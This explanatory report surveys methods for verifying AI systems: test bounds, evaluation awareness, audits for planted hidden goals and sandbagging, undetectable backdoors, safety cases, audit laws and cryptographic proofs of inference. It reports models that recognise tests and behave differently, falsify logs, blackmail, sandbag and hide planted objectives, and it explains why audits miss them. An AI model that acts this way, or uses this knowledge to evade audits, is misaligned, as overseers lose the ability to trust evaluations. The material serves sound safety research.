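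One way around this obstacle is to give the successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one trustworthy without contradicting Löb's theorem. John Harrison did something similar for the proof assistant HOL Light in 2006. He used it to prove the consistency of a version without one of its axioms, and he proved the consistency of the full logic after adding a stronger axiom. But if a system keeps rewriting itself, each generation needs a weaker proof system than the last, and a finite supply of stronger systems would run out.

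Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it is allowed a tiny amount of imprecision. They proved that suitable probabilities exist but gave no practical way to compute them. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that learns to trust its own later beliefs in a certain sense. It can be computed in principle but is far too slow to use, and its main guarantees hold only in the long run.

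The most practical option is to avoid having to trust the successor in general. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that a system must supply a proof with each action, which a small fixed program checks. The old version doesn't have to prove anything about how the successor reasons, because a bad proof will fail the check. But the system must not be able to rewrite the checker, and people need their own reasons to trust the checker and its rules.

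Language models currently judge safety without using proofs, so Löb's theorem isn't what stops them from certifying that their successors are safe. Sonnet 5 relied on audit scores when it retrained the early version of Opus 4.8. To replace those scores with a proof, Chen and colleagues would first have to define each of the ten failures exactly.

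## What can tests and outside audits establish?

Without a proof, the refund company can still test its assistant and let outsiders examine it. Suppose it tries the assistant on 10,000 emails and finds no wrongful refund. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

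$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the assistant passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%. If it handles a million emails a day, a perfect test result is compatible with up to 300 wrongful refunds a day.

The company would need three million tests without a failure to get the bound down to one failure a day. At a minute per result, judging them would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. A single failure among the original 10,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.047%, or 470 failures a day. The tests also have to be independent. If a program generated all 10,000 emails from 50 templates, they might provide little more evidence than 50 emails would, and 50 tests without a failure only give a bound of about 6%.

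The bound also assumes that the test emails come from the same distribution as real ones, and that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as with customers. Fraudsters break the first assumption because they look for wording that works and reuse it. A trick that appears in none of the 10,000 test emails could appear in thousands of real ones next week. The company can break the same assumption by adjusting the assistant until it passes a fixed set of tests, because those emails are then no longer a random sample of what the assistant will face.

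### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 transcripts of chats and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's other models.

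These scores depend partly on how the researchers collected the transcripts. Sessions written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model that judged them, and public transcripts may differ from a company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which shows what a model can recognise when asked, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

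Models sometimes write, without being asked, that they may be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on part of the training of OpenAI's o3. Over this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training aimed to improve performance on ordinary tasks and included no alignment tests.

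OpenAI's follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), examines models' broader habit of reasoning about who might be grading or watching them. In one test that tempts the model to falsify log entries, 54.9% of o3's attempts late in the same training contained such reasoning and 95.2% contained misconduct. In the released version, the figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only to stop writing about graders.

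A model can behave differently when it detects a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the model never resorted to blackmail in ordinary runs, which implies an upper bound of about 1.7% on its blackmail rate. But the rate was 7.2% when the activations related to tests and fiction were removed. The 1.7% bound may therefore not hold in situations that the model treats as real.

Other research has found a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they stated that they were in a test. So the size of the problem probably varies between models and tests.

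In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, whatever it would do otherwise. If the assistant recognised 80% of the 10,000 test emails as tests, only the other 2,000 would be informative, and the bound would rise to 0.15%, or 1,500 failures a day. The company usually can't make this correction because it doesn't know which tests the model recognised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The evaluator considered its results unreliable because the model had so often said it was being tested.

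### What an auditor can see

An outside auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets the auditor see. Suppose the question is whether customers' surnames affect their refunds.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Send the same email under many surnames and compare the decisions |
| White-box | Weights and activations as well | Change the activations for the surname, or retrain a copy of the model and see what changes |
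| Organisational | Training data, logs, internal test results, staff | Look for biased decisions in the training examples and for customer complaints about them |

An auditor with black-box access can show that a failure is possible by finding one example. The auditor can also put statistical bounds on the failure rate, but has to trust that customers get the same model, though a cryptographic proof might confirm this. White-box access also lets the auditor use formal verifiers and interpretability tools.

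Organisational access is the only one of the three that can reveal selective reporting. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is exactly at the upper bound, so that a set of 10,000 tests has a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the company ran 20 such sets, the probability that at least one came out clean would be

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

The company could publish that one and not disclose the rest. An auditor with full access to the model but not to the company's records could not know this.

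### Searching a model for a planted goal

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a goal in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective. Those three could inspect the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

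That exercise concerned a single model, and a team can't repeat it once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. The researchers made these from Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, by planting one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess.

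The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only black-box access, raised this to 58.0%. It has another language model write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

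White-box tools helped less. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The agent often failed to use what the tools found. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming contest formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent, or a person, might have seen the connection.

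How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a hidden goal of its own.

Later methods have done well on planted behaviours. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of weights that makes a model report what it has learned to do. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs on AuditBench, about the same as the 58.0% for the best black-box tool. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a model's activations with those of several reference models and examines what the comparison leaves unexplained. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand,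 ranked first. But the ranking compares conversations related to the objective with unrelated ones, so an auditor who doesn't know the objective would first have to find such conversations.

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often auditors would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute led the exercise, in which one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

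A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

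Training was still the most useful technique. Training on a single correct example from a test restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model was a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues claim no statistical guarantees because they had only ten models, including those from a trial round, and one team of auditors.

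Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that emerge during training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its activations, whereas a goal that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely. In some cases, planted goals could be harder to find. A model that had to plan its own sandbagging might reveal the plan in its chain of thought, but the models that Taylor and colleagues studied had learned to underperform without planning.

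These success rates limit how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal is still

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.42}{0.10 \times 0.42 + 0.90} \approx 4.5\%.$$

With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group, it would be 8%, hardly lower than before the audit.

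### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

Better tools could raise these rates, but they can't catch everything a dishonest developer might plant. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that finding some backdoors would take more computation than anyone could carry out.

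Their result for black-box access is very general. Someone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor to it, and nobody can tell the two versions apart by sending inputs and comparing outputs. The proof assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can feasibly forge, an assumption that much of internet security also depends on.

The result for white-box access covers only certain simple training methods, in which part of the network consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. For these methods, even an auditor who has the weights, architecture and training data can't detect the backdoor. The developer can use the agreed algorithm and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, such as distinguishing pure noise from data with a faint pattern in a secret direction. This problem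 is closely related to problems that modern encryption relies on.

This result also limits formal verification. A sound verifier never certifies a network that has a backdoor. If a fast, sound verifier could certify honestly trained networks of this kind as free of backdoors, its verdicts would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Such a verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honestly trained networks too, unless the developer supplies further evidence about how they were trained.

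The white-box theorem doesn't cover transformers trained in the usual way, and neither theorem is evidence that backdoors arise by accident. Audits can still find ordinary faults and clumsier backdoors. But an auditor who finds no backdoor can't rule out that a skilled and dishonest developer planted one.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the model only randomised inputs, so the trigger never reaches it. The self-correcting programs of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld use the same idea, and both need a mathematical structure that refund decisions don't have. The sandbagging exercise included an informal version of this kind of repair, in which training on one correct example restored the sandbaggers' performance even though the auditors couldn't reliably identify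 them.

### Safety cases and system cards

A company usually has to combine several kinds of evidence. It can do this in a safety case, which is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The person writing the safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones until there is evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how the idea came to AI from older safety-critical industries.

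The refund company's main claim might be that the assistant loses less than $10,000 a month to wrongful refunds. This could depend on three smaller claims:

- The payment software never releases more than $200 without a manager's signature, which the company has proved.
- Wrongful refunds below $200 are rare, which it has tested.
- Staff notice a sudden rise in refunds within a day, which they have managed in drills.

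If the argument needs all three claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. The proof for the payment software can't make up for weak evidence about the staff. Writing the argument down lets a critic see what kind of support each claim has. Li and colleagues add that a safety case built on tests the model can recognise must allow for the possibility that the model behaves differently in real use.

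Developers of large models publish conclusions worded as judgements in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Part of the argument is that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing "very low alignment risk". If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, this part of the argument would fail too.

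The summary in Fable 5's system card originally described the risk as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" in June to match a later section. Neither phrase is a number, so an outsider couldn't have calculated which was right. The system card for Fable 5.1, from September, refers to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic was right to revise its judgement in light of new evidence, but a company that had proved a theorem about its model would have had to question only the theorem's assumptions.

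### What audit laws require

As of early October 2026, the main laws and agreements on AI audits mostly require testing, documentation and independent review. None requires a developer to prove mathematically that a model is safe.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. OpenAI's published governance framework covers these duties and those under California's law on the most capable ("frontier") models. The EU act also sets standards of accuracy and robustness for high-risk uses such as hiring, but it lets developers assess their own compliance for many of these uses. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

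California has started to regulate AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, and SB 813 governs how outside organisations can assess whether an AI system complies with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyses an early version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits under any state law. A registry helps customers choose an auditor, but it doesn't require companies to hire one.

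The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a committee of the company's board. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but the accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Earlier that month, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do.

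Illinois has the strictest AI audit requirement of any US state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York impose safety and reporting duties on large developers but don't require this audit.

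The full title of *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois law as making companies "prove safety steps". Here, "prove" means showing an auditor that the company follows its own published framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build weapons or escapes its developer's control. If a company promised in its framework to run 10,000 tests for a dangerous behaviour, the auditor could confirm that it ran them and reported the results correctly. Even if the model passed every test, it could still fail 300 times in a million uses.

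## What do cryptographic proofs about AI computation prove?

Each audit in the previous section examined one model, but a customer can't tell from an answer which model produced it. Suppose a lender decides on loan applications using a hosted AI model that an outside auditor has approved. The provider could later send some applications to a smaller model to save money. Hash-chained logs, hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can provide evidence about what happened, but they differ greatly in cost and in whom the lender has to trust.

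### Hash-chained logs

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and nobody has ever found two different inputs with the same output. In a hash-chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ \text{entry}_i).$$

If someone changes entry 400 of 1,000 from "refused" to "approved", $h_{400}$ changes, and so do the 600 fingerprints after it. Anyone who kept $h_{1000}$ can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches. Two different logs could end in the same fingerprint only if two different inputs to $H$ gave the same output, and nobody knows how to find such inputs.

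The copy has to be stored where the log keeper can't change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, points out that someone with full control of the database can rewrite the whole table, including the fingerprints. Only checking against a fingerprint stored elsewhere would reveal this.

Logs of this kind are an old idea and take little computation. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) aims to take less than a millisecond to log each event, and the logging time doesn't depend on the size of the model.

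A hash chain protects only what someone wrote into the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. A hash-chained log also can't establish which weights were running, because an entry naming the approved model is only the provider's claim.

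### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated region with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how such a processor can show a remote customer what it is running. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code loaded at the start. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the fingerprint and that number, so the customer can tell that the report is new. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the published code. If that code also fingerprints the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the report, the customer knows which model is running.

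Hardware attestation is a statement signed by a chip, so its reliability depends on the chip. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the customer has to trust the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and its protection against side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the IT company noze, notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 chips guarantee. This exclusion is a problem if the customer suspects the provider, because the provider may have the chips in its own building.

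Attestation is cheap enough to sell commercially. Phala's product page *Google* (2026) offers Google's Gemma 4 31B on attested hardware for $0.46 per million output tokens. Attestation adds almost no proving time, because the chip runs the model as usual and only has to sign a report.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment $C$, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights, and then proves for an input $x$ and an output $y$ that it knows weights $w$ with

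$$\text{commit}(w) = C \quad\text{and}\quad f_w(x) = y.$$

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The provider runs the model and keeps every intermediate number. It then has to give the customer's computer a proof that these numbers follow from the committed weights and the input.

Most of the computation consists of sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol can check these without repeating them. Take the weights 3 and 5 and the activations 2 and 4. The provider claims that the sum of products is $3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26$. It draws a line through each pair, $W(t) = 3 + 2t$ and $X(t) = 2 + 2t$, so that $t = 0$ gives the first number and $t = 1$ the second. It then sends the product of the two lines:

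$$p(t) = (3 + 2t)(2 + 2t) = 6 + 10t + 4t^2.$$

The checker confirms that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. It then picks a random number $r$ and asks the provider for $W(r)$ and $X(r)$. The provider must show that these values are consistent with its commitments, and the checker tests whether $p(r) = W(r)X(r)$.

A provider that claimed 27 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if $r$ is one of two billion possible values, the false claim goes undetected with probability at most one in a billion. A sum of $2^n$ terms takes $n$ such rounds. In practice, the provider computes $r$ by hashing the earlier messages, so it can put the whole exchange in one file.

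Functions such as the exponential in softmax don't reduce to sums of products. For these, the provider proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a fixed table.

The exchange above still leaks information, since $p(0) = 6$ is the product of the first weight and the first activation. A zero-knowledge version hides such values with random masks. Without masks, repeated proofs would gradually reveal the secret weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) estimates that about 20,000 proofs from its unmasked system would be enough.

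The guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions about the cryptography, a provider with realistic computing power has almost no chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. For Sable, Solberg puts that chance at $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$.

### Proving times in 2025 and 2026

*DiFR* (2025) reported that one system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving has since become much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from small models. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,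 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its speed and costs.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Time to check a proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 174 tokens per minute | 1 to 3.7 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | About 110 tokens per second | 17 seconds | Yes |

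DeepProve ran on ordinary processors and the other two each used a single graphics processor, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. Still, proving has become much faster. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Maverick model. FlashProve's rate works out at about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, but it handles requests in batches of 24, so a full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes.

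Proofs still take much more computation than running the model. FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-processor time as ordinary software did for the same texts. It also needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, though one commitment covers about 16 million requests. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to use FlashProve in a product yet.

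The start-up Attestable claims a speed of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. As of August 2026, noze had found nothing that would let an outsider repeat the measurement, and the company hadn't named its proof system.

Another way to reduce the work of proving is to prove only a random sample of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion parameters, in a single run. A provider that never ran the real model would get most layers wrong, and almost any sample would expose it. But if a provider tampered with only one layer out of 80, a check of 10 random layers would miss the change seven times out of eight.

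### What the fine print of a proof covers

FlashProve's default proof covers the single token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but Solberg notes that its test is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top-ranked choice. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and where the reply stops.

The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the original. A proof needs an exact function, and rounding makes this difficult, as it does in formal verification, so FlashProve and Sable replace the network with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

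These differences add up over a reply. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that runs the usual version therefore often couldn't produce an exact proof, and would have to serve customers the integer version instead. That may be acceptable, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a standard knowledge test.

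FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean. The fast verifier, which customers would normally use, has only been checked by testing, and it agreed with the reference verifier on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that a person still has to check whether the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

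### Auditing a model that stays secret

The same methods can prove the result of an audit. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on those data produced those weights. An auditor then chooses a function of the data and weights, and the developer publishes the function's value with a proof that it is correct.

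The experiments used image classifiers and a small film recommender. Estimating where the recommender ranked a film to within 5 percentage points cost $0.42, and doing so to within 1 point cost $10.59. Comparing about 1,000 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which cost $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations. The protocol reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against manipulation of the training data before the developer commits to the data.

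To prove a test score, the auditor first publishes a hash of the questions, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor then reveals the questions. This order stops the developer from tuning the weights to the questions and the auditor from changing the questions to suit the model. With 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each, FlashProve could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, and anyone could count how many were right. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) also lets an auditor choose the inputs for testing a committed model's performance. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a 512-token input, zkLLMPoT took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers.

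In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) run the test inside secure hardware. The auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test code, and the developer sends in the encrypted weights, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. When customers use the model later, each answer comes with a signed statement that the same model produced it.

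Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, at 1.84 tokens per second. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics processor. They expect secure graphics processors to reduce the overhead to perhaps a factor of five. Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon.

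A proved score still has the limits of any test result, including the possibility that the model recognised the test.

### A refused loan with a valid proof

Suppose the lender's model is simple enough to write down. It computes

$$s = \text{income} - \text{debt} - 30z,$$

in thousands of dollars, and approves a loan if $s$ is at least 20. The variable $z$ is 1 for applicants from one particular district and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from that district earns $60,000 and owes $15,000. Her score is $60 - 15 - 30 = 15$, so the model refuses the loan. Anywhere else in the city, she would have scored 45.

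She receives all the evidence she asks for. The hash chain shows that nobody has changed the record of her application since the lender deposited the fingerprint. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the approved model returned "refuse" for the application on file. Both are valid, but neither shows whether living in that district is a good reason to refuse a loan. The zero-knowledge proof certifies that the 30 was subtracted correctly while keeping that number secret from her.

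The proof would be just as valid if a clerk had entered her income as $6,000. If the model had added an explanation citing insufficient income, the proof would show that the model produced that explanation, whether or not it was true.

She could ask the lender for a second proof, for the same application with a different district. If the committed model returns "approve", the two proofs establish that the district decided her case, and the lender can't blame a different version of the model. But somebody has to suspect the district first, and the lender has to agree to run the second application. The two proofs also cover only one applicant, so she can't learn from them how many others the model refused for the same reason.

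### Catching a provider that swaps the model

Cryptographic proofs are much more useful against a provider that replaces the audited model. The auditor's report can include the commitment $C$, and the lender can check every proof against it. If a different model generated the answer, the provider can't produce a valid proof that it came from the audited model, unless both models give the same answer for that input.

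Without proofs, it is hard to detect when a provider swaps in a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer those with the right model, or that mix replies from two models. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats swapping a small share of replies as the hard case, because it saves the provider money and leaves most replies unchanged. Honest providers also change settings such as the randomness of the output without announcing it, so an unusual reply is weak evidence of a swap.

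The lender wouldn't need a proof of every decision. Say the provider serves the integer version of the model, records all its replies in a hash-chained log and deposits the latest fingerprint with the auditor. The auditor then picks 60 replies at random and demands proofs for them. If a cheaper model wrote 5% of the replies, the chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 4.6\%.$$

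The provider can't replace the swapped replies once it learns which ones the auditor picked, because the fingerprints would no longer match.

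## Can a system be proved safe when its learned part cannot be?

A cryptographic proof can show which network produced an answer, but not how that network will behave. Engineers can sometimes instead prove something about the network's output or the software that acts on it, such as that the refund company's software never pays more than $200 without a manager's signature.

### Letting a small program check the output

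If a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, a proof assistant such as Lean can check the proof. Lean has many components that help people and AI systems find proofs, and any of them could have bugs. But they all have to produce the proof in full detail, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. A bug in another component might stop someone from finding a proof, but it can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof.

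Lean's kernel is small enough for experts to read, and programmers have written independent checkers for the same proofs. The talk *Provably Safe AI* mentions a 350-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath that is smaller still.

A user also has to check the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An unreliable or deceptive model could add an axiom that states what it was supposed to prove. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so this is easy to detect. It is much harder to tell whether the theorem means what the user thinks it means, because someone had to translate an ordinary question into a formal statement.

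### A valid proof from the wrong rule

Say the refund company's policy reads: "Refunds are available only within 30 days of delivery." Let $D$ be the number of days since delivery, and let $R$ mean that a refund is due. The correct translation is

$$R \to D \le 30.$$

A model might turn this around and write

$$D \le 30 \to R,$$

which makes every recent order refundable. Now a customer asks for a refund on day 20 for a vase that he dropped, and the assistant replies that a refund is due. With the wrong rule, this follows in one step, since 20 is less than 30. The proof is valid, and Lean's kernel would accept it. With the right rule, nothing follows about a refund on day 20, because the rule can only exclude refunds.

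The error is easy to miss because both formulas contain the same symbols, but trying a few cases can reveal it. On day 45, for example, the right rule proves that no refund is due, while the wrong rule gives no answer.

Adding a correct rule can make the problem worse. If the policy also excludes items that the customer broke, the wrong first rule implies that the customer is due a refund for the vase, and the new rule implies that they aren't. In standard logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that only looked for a proof could approve any answer about this order.

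### Automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, as part of its Bedrock Guardrails. A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model turns it into variables, such as the number of days since delivery, and logical rules that connect them. The customer can read, edit and test the rules. When the service is running, language models translate each question and answer into statements about the variables, and a solver checks these statements against the rules.

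| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules and the stated facts |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | The answer could be true or false, depending on facts that nobody has stated |
| Impossible | The rules and stated facts contradict one another |

The service can also return a result indicating that the text was ambiguous, that the problem was too complex, or that it found nothing it could translate. To detect ambiguity, it translates the same text several times and checks whether the translations agree. For the customer who dropped the vase, the assistant's answer would be "valid" under the reversed rule and "satisfiable" under the correct one. If the service used both the reversed rule and the rule about broken items, the result would be "impossible", which would at least alert the staff.

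The service can check only claims that the policy's variables can express. It can't check whether the customer gave the right delivery date or whether the policy is lawful. Only the solver's step is a proof. Learned models do the translation before that step, so a "valid" result is only as reliable as the translation and the staff's review of the rules.

Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) apply the same division of labour to software in *Imandra CodeLogician*. A language model translates source code into a formal model, and a reasoning engine either proves a property for all inputs or finds a counterexample. Their company sells the tool. On its own benchmark, adding the tool closed an accuracy gap of 41 to 47 percentage points, but the benchmark's correct answers came from the same kind of formal analysis. The proofs apply to the formal model, so a mistranslation could hide a bug in the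 original code.

### Which answers can a checker fully settle?

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin distinguishes between checking that an answer is correct and checking that it is complete. Suppose a model is asked to solve $x^2 = 4$ and answers $x = 2$. Substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution, but doesn't reveal that the model missed $-2$. A program that solves the equation algebraically can prove that there are exactly two solutions.

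Yin argues that a verifier can prove completeness only for properties that someone can specify formally, such as those in mathematics or a fixed set of rules. For open questions about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, it can at best compare the answer with a reliable outside reference. Given the delivery date, a checker could settle whether an order is past the 30-day limit, but not whether the vase was already broken when it arrived.

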